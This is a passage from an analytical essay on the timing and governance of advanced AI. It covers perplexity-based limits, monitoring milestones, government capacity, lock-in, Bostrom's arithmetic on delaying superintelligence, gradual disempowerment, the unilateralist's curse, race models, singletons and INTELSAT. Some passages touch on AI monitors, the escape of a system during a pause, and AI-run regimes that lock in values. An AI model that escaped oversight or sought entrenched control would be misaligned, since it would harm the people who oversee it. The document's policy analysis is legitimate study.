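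A limit based on perplexity may also miss much of the progress in AI. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Between those releases, the company improved its models mostly through later stages of training, which perplexity does not measure. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of that progress. Developers also split text into pieces in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare.

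Pachocki wants developers to stay below the first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI. One example is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) says the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Without these details, a developer under pressure to continue could declare almost any improvement sufficient.

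### Building government capacity before writing heavy rules

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, argue that because governments know little about AI, they should invest heavily now in their ability to understand and respond to it, while putting off burdensome rules that might turn out to be wrong. Winter and Bullock call this approach radical optionality. A government could, for example, hire technical experts, require companies to report accidents and protect employees who reveal dangers. If AI then proved less dangerous than feared, the government could cut these programmes and lose little.

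Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a strict licensing law will prove necessary. The law has a value of 100 if it is needed and −40 if it is not, so passing it now has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 40 = 2. Building capacity subtracts 5 but lets the government pass the law only if it turns out to be needed, which gives an expected value of 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 25.

This assumes that the government always acts in time, but capacity is still the better choice as long as the chance of that is above about 23 per cent. If the law is 80 per cent likely to prove necessary, however, passing it now is worth 72, and waiting is better only if the chance that the government acts in time is above 96 per cent. People who expect superintelligence within two years and people who expect ordinary technical progress can therefore accept the same reasoning and reach opposite conclusions about the law.

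Governments often act too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. By contrast, he notes, within four years AI went from barely writing a correct line of code to writing most of the code at leading AI companies. Training skilled staff is especially slow. Amodei models his embedded evaluators on the supervisors who work inside banks, and bank examiners take years to train.

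That is a strong argument for starting to build capacity early, whether or not one favors strict rules. It also suggests that legal powers alone are not enough. The American government had the power to force Fable 5 offline in June 2026, but the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the evidence justified the order. Emergency powers can also be hard to take back, and a government that gains control over the most capable AI systems might use them to entrench itself.

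### Decisions to postpone, and decisions that will not wait

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then take as long as it needs to decide what kind of future it wants before committing to one. He called this second stage the long reflection. William MacAskill made a similar case in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), arguing that earlier generations were confident of moral views that most people now reject, and that our own views probably contain errors too.

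Lock-in would end the reflection early. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how advanced AI could make lock-in possible. Until now, even the strictest regimes have changed, because rulers die, successors disagree and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. A regime run by AI could store an exact record of its founders' aims, keep many copies to guard against errors and use AI systems that never age to carry those aims out. The three think such institutions could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years. A regime of this kind would never have to leave, unlike the occupiers of Japan, whose departure allowed the Diet to abolish elected school boards.

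MacAskill noticed a paradox in his own proposal, since keeping the future open means stopping anyone from closing it, which may require making some institutions permanent. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that a long reflection would need something like a world government to hold back change for centuries, and that such a government could itself become the disaster it was meant to prevent. His objection is strong against a worldwide freeze on all change, but weaker against a ban on only a few acts, such as seizing permanent power.

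Even a society willing to wait could not postpone every important choice. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, consider what would happen if AI compressed a century of technical progress into a decade. At that rate, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day. People could leave many hard problems to the better AI advisers that would soon exist. Other problems would arrive before those advisers did, or whoever moved first would settle them. These include who controls the most powerful AI, how to limit new weapons, who may claim resources in space and whether digital minds have rights.

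MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some agreements are easier to reach early, before anyone knows who will be ahead. Two countries that each have an even chance of leading in space may both prefer to share its resources, but once one had a clear lead, it would have little reason to agree. Uncertainty about who will gain makes agreement easier here, although Fernandez and Rodrik showed that it can also block a good reform. An early agreement can be temporary. For example, countries could ban all claims beyond the solar system for 50 years, which would prevent a race and leave the final rules to people who know more.

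### The price of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assessed the harm of delaying superintelligence. He considered only the interests of people alive today and assumed that a safe superintelligence could cure ageing and most diseases. On those assumptions, building it resembles a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

In his simplest calculation, people alive now have about 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On these figures, building superintelligence raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97 per cent.

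This calculation compares building much stronger AI now with never building it. Comparing it with building the AI a year later gives a much less startling answer. About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, a year's delay saves lives overall if it reduces that chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points (0.75 × the 0.8 chance of avoiding catastrophe). Safety research that cut the risk from 20 to 15 per cent in a year would easily justify the wait. The disagreement is largely about how fast the risk would fall, which nobody has measured.

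Delay would also burden older people more than younger ones. An 80-year-old with a 5 per cent chance of dying within the year should accept the delay only if it cuts the risk by at least four percentage points, while a 20-year-old should accept it even for a cut of less than a tenth of a point.

Bostrom's fuller models let quality of life and safety improve over time. In many of them, the best course is to reach the necessary ability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the real system. Amodei's reason for dismissing a pause in 2023 was similar. However, this timing places the pause when a company has most to gain from skipping it, and when theft or escape of the system would do the most harm. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

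The answer changes if future generations count. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that, for a utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The two papers answer different moral questions, so they do not contradict each other. The 97 per cent figure gives no weight to people who are not yet born.

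### Small steps that nobody can take back

Advocates of pacing and of the long reflection assume that people with more time will be better able to correct their mistakes. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues challenge this assumption in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence through a long series of small, sensible steps, without any AI system seizing power.

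In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can strike, rebel or refuse. People lose this leverage as AI replaces them in each role, even if their formal rights stay the same. A government that collects most of its revenue from a few AI companies may come to resemble an oil state, which can neglect its citizens because it does not depend on their taxes.

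Suppose a city lets AI recommend which building permits to grant. The recommendations are good, so officials stop checking most of them, and the city doesn't replace officials who retire. Builders begin using AI to design plans that the system will approve. In the first year, the city could go back to reviewing applications by hand in an afternoon. After 15 years, it would have no experienced officials and too many applications to review by hand, even though it never made a decision that looked irreversible. Household farming in China became irreversible in much the same way, so this process isn't unique to AI. It can also protect changes that people want.

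Changes in one part of society can make it harder to resist changes in another. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers with AI can fund lobbying against rules that would protect those workers, and AI-written news and entertainment may make the replacement seem normal. A city, firm or country that resists these changes risks falling behind its competitors. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that AI systems that obey their users would not be enough to prevent this process, since each user may have good reason to take it further.

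One answer is that people would also have capable AI working for them. A loyal assistant could warn voters that they were losing power and help them organise, which few people have the time or knowledge to do now. Another is that people can keep influence without being economically necessary. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies rarely dare to cut their pensions. This comparison is limited, because pensioners live among younger people who still work, serve in the army and expect to grow old, and there is no example of a society in which almost nobody was needed.

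A slow process also gives people time to notice it, as long as somebody is measuring. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to develop ways of tracking human influence. For instance, a city could publish the share of permits that a person actually examined, and a country could track how much of its tax revenue came from wages. Without such figures, a slow loss of influence might be harder to resist than a sudden one, because no single year would bring enough change to alarm anybody.

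Some people suspect that AI companies intend to hand control to AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz reports that researchers at several companies have rejected the idea, but he doubts they have a workable alternative. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, for example, wants people to stay in charge by using trustworthy AI to monitor other AI systems. This would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one.

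Pacing AI development would do little to slow the permit office's adoption of AI. A 14-day wait before a model does AI research does not affect how quickly cities, banks and armies adopt existing models. If companies had stopped all training in December 2026, the models that already existed could still have replaced many officials.

### Institutions that already set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but doubt that its effects will keep up. They argue that the speed of social change will depend mostly on how people and organisations change. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier pointed to electric power, which took decades to make factories much more productive because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. A hospital that buys an AI system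 likewise has to test it, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

If they are right, existing institutions impose a kind of staging. Each hospital can stop after a trial, and others can learn from its experience. Governments would also have more time to build the capacity that Winter and Bullock want. But the benefit of this staging depends on good decisions along the way, and competition may push hospitals to adopt a system before the first results are in. Slow adoption is also the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

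Outside institutions have much less control over research inside AI companies. A laboratory needs no permit to have a new model write its code, and its skilled staff are eager to use it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and WPXI reports that METR attributed much of this to AI itself. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume it leads to superintelligence. A legal waiting period would affect this research directly, unlike slow-moving hospitals and courts.

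For the rest of society, Kapoor and colleagues recommend reforming institutions and making them better able to withstand failures and attacks. The city in the example could randomly select one permit in 20 for people to decide without AI. That would cost some money every year, but it would show how often the system was wrong and keep enough experienced officials to train others if the city wanted to go back to having people decide all permits.

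## What changes when no single actor sets the pace

A city can return building permit decisions to its officials without anyone else's consent, but an AI company that slows down has much less control over the outcome because its rivals can carry on. Models of staging mostly assume a single decision-maker who takes a step, looks at the result, and then continues or turns back. They therefore give one actor four separate powers: to set the pace, observe the results, undo a step, and stop others from acting.

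### Who held which powers

| Actor | Set the pace | Observe results | Undo a step | Stop others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France in its German satellite states | Yes | Partly | Yes | Until 1813 |
| Occupiers of Japan | Yes | Partly | Yes | Until 1952 |
| Polish government, 1990 | Mostly | Yes | Prices easily, sales of firms with difficulty | Mostly |
| Russian government, 1992 | Partly | Partly | As in Poland | No, managers were already taking property |
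| Chinese Communist Party | Yes | Partly, through local officials | Easily at first, less so later | Mostly |
| Occupiers of Iraq | Yes | Poorly | Slowly, until they gave the power away | No |
| Burkina Faso's government | Yes | Partly | Yes, for mosquitoes without a drive | Only within its borders |
| OpenAI with GPT-2 | For its own model | Poorly | No | No |
| Anthropic with Fable 5 | For its own model | Mostly | Yes | No |

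A government can usually use its courts and police to stop others within its own territory, so models of national reform can leave this power out without much loss. Companies and neighbouring states can't assume they have it, and without it the other three powers are weaker.

Waiting loses much of its value if somebody else can act in the meantime. In the valley example, waiting was worth 30 to the owner and developing at once was worth 20. Suppose a neighbour might develop the land first and take all the gains. The owner should then develop at once if the neighbour's chance of moving first is above one in three. Russia's privatisers reasoned similarly about managers who were stripping state firms.

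Undoing a step also achieves less when others have taken the same step. OpenAI could have stopped its staged release in August 2019, but by then two graduates had published a model the size of the full GPT-2. It is also harder to learn from a trial. A country that tests a gene drive on one island learns little from comparing it with the next island if a neighbouring country has released a drive there.

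Small individual risks also add up. If five laboratories can each release a dangerous technology, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With 20 laboratories it is 88 per cent. To keep the total risk at 10 per cent, each of the five would have to cut its own chance to about 2 per cent. If all five instead relied on the same adviser and always made the same choice, the total risk would stay at 10 per cent without any such cut.

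### The unilateralist's curse

People can cause harm without being greedy or reckless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that well-meaning actors will go ahead with harmful actions too often if each relies on its own judgement. One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

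In their model, each of N actors wants to carry out a plan only if it would benefit everyone on balance. The plan has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each actor's estimate is V plus a random error. The errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. The chance that somebody goes ahead is then

chance that someone acts = 1 − F(−V)^N

where F(−V) is the chance that one actor's estimate is below zero. Suppose the plan is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One actor alone has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead. With five actors, the chance that at least one does so is 58 per cent.

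The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, and the highest of many estimates is likely to be too high. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder may have paid too much (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*).

The same arithmetic works against good plans when every actor has a veto. If a plan is worth +1 and all five actors must agree, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one blocks it. In Martinelli and Tommasi's model, groups blocked reform to protect their own interests, but in this example honest mistakes are enough to block a good plan.

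Bostrom and colleagues say that the problem is milder, but does not disappear, when people can undo the action. People still waste resources reversing mistakes, and those who disagree may waste more by repeatedly doing and undoing the action.

One remedy is for each actor to demand stronger evidence before acting alone. If good and bad plans are equally common, and typical errors are as large as the typical value of a plan, an actor who is one of four should go ahead only when its own estimate is above 1, instead of above zero. Another remedy is a majority vote. In the example with five actors and a plan worth −1, the chance that at least three misjudge it is 3 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for a single decision-maker. This advantage shrinks if the voters share the same mistaken information, and disappears if the losing side goes ahead anyway.

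Voluntary restraint has sometimes worked. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines for resuming the work. The pause lasted only months, and the scientists could expect to continue afterwards, so it is weak evidence that rivals would accept a pause of many years.

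*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that society has often benefited from people who acted without general consent. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought this wrong. But they add that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse does not affect every actor merely because they act independently. This fits Bostrom and colleagues' finding that fully rational actors would allow for the curse.

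The historical objection is weakest for technologies that could do enormous and permanent harm, because a society may lose more from one irreversible release than it gains from many mavericks.

### Rivals who want to win

Competition adds a motive to hurry even when everyone understands the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70 per cent chance that its AI works well and a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

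Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, the n teams settle on

safety = µ ÷ (e × n)

or on full safety if this comes to more than 1. At that level, a team that cut its safety slightly would gain as much from a better chance of winning as it would lose from a greater risk of disaster. A large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, so teams take more care. More teams or greater enmity lead them to take less.

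With µ set at 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In the model, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about capability than when they know nothing. A leader who sees a rival close behind has good reason to cut safety, and a team that knows it is weak may gamble. But the teams learn only who is ahead, and never that a particular design is dangerous, which is the kind of information staging is meant to produce. The result therefore may not count against openness about such dangers.

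The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that each team chooses its safety level once, that the first AI determines the outcome, and that there are no regulators, customers or treaties. The model is more useful for showing which changes would help. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and favouring technical approaches in which skimping on safety brings little advantage.

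A unilateral delay does none of these things. When Anthropic postponed training its next model by six weeks, no rival had to wait. Lifland estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous abilities by only two to three days. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, warn that a race makes developers less willing to accept delays for testing safety methods. They suggest that a path may be better if it gives some actor enough of a lead to stabilise the world in an emergency. That actor could take central control of the dangerous technology, or monitor everyone and intercept any attempt to use it destructively.

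### What a single ruler still lacks

Even a ruler without rivals acts through other people. Officials in Berg ignored a French decree, and the occupation authority in Japan depended on Japanese ministries. Subordinates also control much of what a ruler learns, as China's policy trials showed.

A ruler also cannot easily make a lasting promise, because anyone with the power to undo every step can also undo a commitment. China's state workers found this out when they lost their guarantee of lifetime employment. Successors are even harder to bind. A careful founder may plan ten small steps but die after the third, leaving the rest to someone impatient.

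The lack of rivals also makes errors harder to detect. If every country adopts the same policy on the same day, nobody can compare it with an alternative, and a ruler who dislikes bad news can suppress critics.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton, the most extreme form of central control, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that almost everyone accepts and enforces.

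The main argument for a singleton is that it could solve problems, such as arms races, that independent states may be unable to solve. It could impose the same testing period on every AI laboratory, so that none would fall behind its rivals by waiting. A singleton need not run everyday life, and could leave people free to pursue very different aims as long as those aims did not threaten a few basic rules.

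The main argument against a singleton is that its failure would affect everybody. When a single country adopts a ruinous economic system today, its people may emigrate, other countries may overtake it, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. Bostrom notes that people under a bad singleton would have none of these protections. Someone who tried to create a singleton by force could also start the kind of war it was supposed to prevent.

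A good singleton could deliberately keep different societies within it, much as China's comparable regions let officials test a reform in one place first. But it would have to tolerate regions whose results showed that its policies were wrong. Bostrom thinks surveillance and other security technology might make a singleton permanently stable. Creating one to make later steps reversible could therefore itself be irreversible, and it would happen before anyone had seen how such a government behaved.

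A technological lead does not automatically produce a singleton. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) consider what might happen after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. In one possibility they list, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope.

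### INTELSAT: many states and one dominant member

States can share control of one technology without creating a world government. In the early 1960s the United States led in communications satellites and wanted a global network quickly, partly to win a victory over the Soviet Union in the space race. It could have built one alone, but Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States invited a small group of allies to join because a shared system would give it more influence in developing countries.

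In August 1964 the founding members signed temporary terms for what became INTELSAT, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization. They agreed to start with an experimental satellite in 1965, then choose a design for global coverage, and improve the system later. COMSAT, an American company created by law in 1962, managed the work. The first satellite went up on time, but the network didn't reach global coverage until 1969, about two years late.

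The members also staged the terms of their cooperation. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) required a report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 and a conference within three months of the report. The permanent terms are in the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981).

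| | Temporary terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61 per cent at first, never less than about half | At most 40 per cent on the board |
| Important decisions, if members could not agree unanimously | American votes plus 12.5 percentage points | Two-thirds of the votes and at least four board members, or all board members but three |
| Manager | COMSAT | COMSAT for six more years, then INTELSAT's own executive |
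| Members' separate systems | Regional systems not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

Under the temporary terms, the United States could block any important decision but could not make one alone. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, some decisions, including the choice of satellite, needed only 8.5 points beyond the American votes. Britain's 8.4 fell just short, but Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the United States could proceed with those three even if all the European members objected.

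Neither the Europeans nor the United States expected the American lead to last. In 1964 the Europeans accepted a weak position in return for a promise to renegotiate when they expected to be stronger, and the United States accepted less influence later in return for speed and control over the first decisions. It used that control to choose satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, which suited developing countries because the ground stations were cheaper. The promised renegotiation let the members revise the voting rules in 1973, but by then the United States had made the technical choice it cared about most.

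Although the review of INTELSAT's temporary terms had a deadline, the terms themselves had no end date, unlike European consent for a modified crop, and stayed in force until a replacement was ready. The members had hoped to finish by January 1970 but took until February 1973, which gave the United States three more years of its favourable terms. They set firmer dates for replacing COMSAT. The board had four years to recommend a new management structure, the members had five to adopt one, and the handover had to be complete after six.

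A member could leave fairly easily, by giving three months' notice and paying its share of existing commitments. The government in Taiwan did so in 1976.

INTELSAT never gained the power to stop outsiders from building rival systems. The Soviet Union and its allies founded one, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik's *Establishment Agreement* sets out its own stages: experiments on free Soviet channels until the end of 1973, then leased channels, then commercial operation. INTELSAT members could also build separate systems after consulting the others, whose findings were only recommendations. INTELSAT kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, mainly because few others had the technology to compete. Competition from national and regional satellites, and then from fibre-optic cables, grew until the members privatised the organisation in 2001.

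These rivals did little harm to the world, since competition between satellite networks mainly makes telephone calls cheaper. But a second laboratory with an unsafe superintelligence could cause a catastrophe however careful the first one was. INTELSAT is therefore good evidence that states can agree quickly on temporary terms and later take power from the strongest member, but it shows little about how to stop a dangerous competitor.

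Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws heavily on INTELSAT but tries to fill this gap. It proposes a project with a legal or practical monopoly on developing AGI, safeguards against dictatorship in the leading country, and as few locked-in decisions as possible. The first two aims conflict, because a monopoly strong enough to stop every rival would also be very valuable to anyone who seized control of it. The 1964 bargain may also be harder to repeat. The United States agreed to give up influence later because it expected its lead to shrink, and a country that expects AI to extend its lead has less reason to agree to that.

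### Outside bodies that pay for reform

International organisations such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Union can't usually order a country to reform, but they can make reform easier or reversal harder. *International Organizations and Structural Reforms* (Galiani, Torre and Torrens, 2015) examines when this helps. In its model, a reform benefits the country as a whole but hurts one group. Supporters must compensate some of the losers to get the reform passed, and opponents may later win power and reverse it, which imposes losses on everyone.

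Suppose a reform has 100 opponents, and the full version costs each of them 10. A smaller version costs them proportionately less, but reversing a reform of any size costs them 400 in total.

| | Opponents the government must compensate | Money available | Size of reform | Losses left uncompensated | Result when opponents win power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside money | 20 | 80 | 40 per cent | 320 | They keep it |
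| Outside money | 20 | 200 | Full | 800 | They reverse it |
| Outside money, stronger opponents | 70 | 700 | Full | 300 | They keep it |

When there is outside money and opponents are weak, reformers pass everything they can, the opponents repeal it when they get the chance, and the next reforming government starts again. Both sides might prefer a moderate reform that lasts, but the reformers can't credibly promise to hold back the next time they are in office. Opponents strong enough to demand wide compensation make reform more expensive but also more durable.

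Making reversal more expensive can backfire. If reversal in the second row cost 600 instead of 400, the opponents would still reverse the reform, and the country would pay more for the reversal. A higher cost prevents reversal only if it exceeds 800. Galiani and colleagues therefore call deliberately high reversal costs a risky strategy, even though their model assumes the reform is good. The risk would be greater under aggregate uncertainty.

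They use the model to explain what happened to reforms in three countries. Argentina reformed aggressively in the 1990s with outside money, compensated few of the losers and undid many of the reforms after its economic crisis of 2001–02. Opponents of reform were more powerful in Brazil, so its reforms were more modest, and they survived the election of a left-wing president in 2002. In Greece, adopting the euro made reversal much more expensive, and in its first months in office in 2015 the anti-austerity party Syriza did not keep its promise to repeal the bailout programmes. The three cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because the countries also differed in their debts, currencies and exposure to economic shocks.

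An outside funder can reduce the risk of reversal by paying for the largest reform that opponents would leave in place, rather than the largest that a friendly government can pass. It can also reserve some money for a crisis. In 1999, new loans helped Brazil avoid a default when its reforms were at risk. Galiani and colleagues think such support can do more good than money that only encourages a government to go further.
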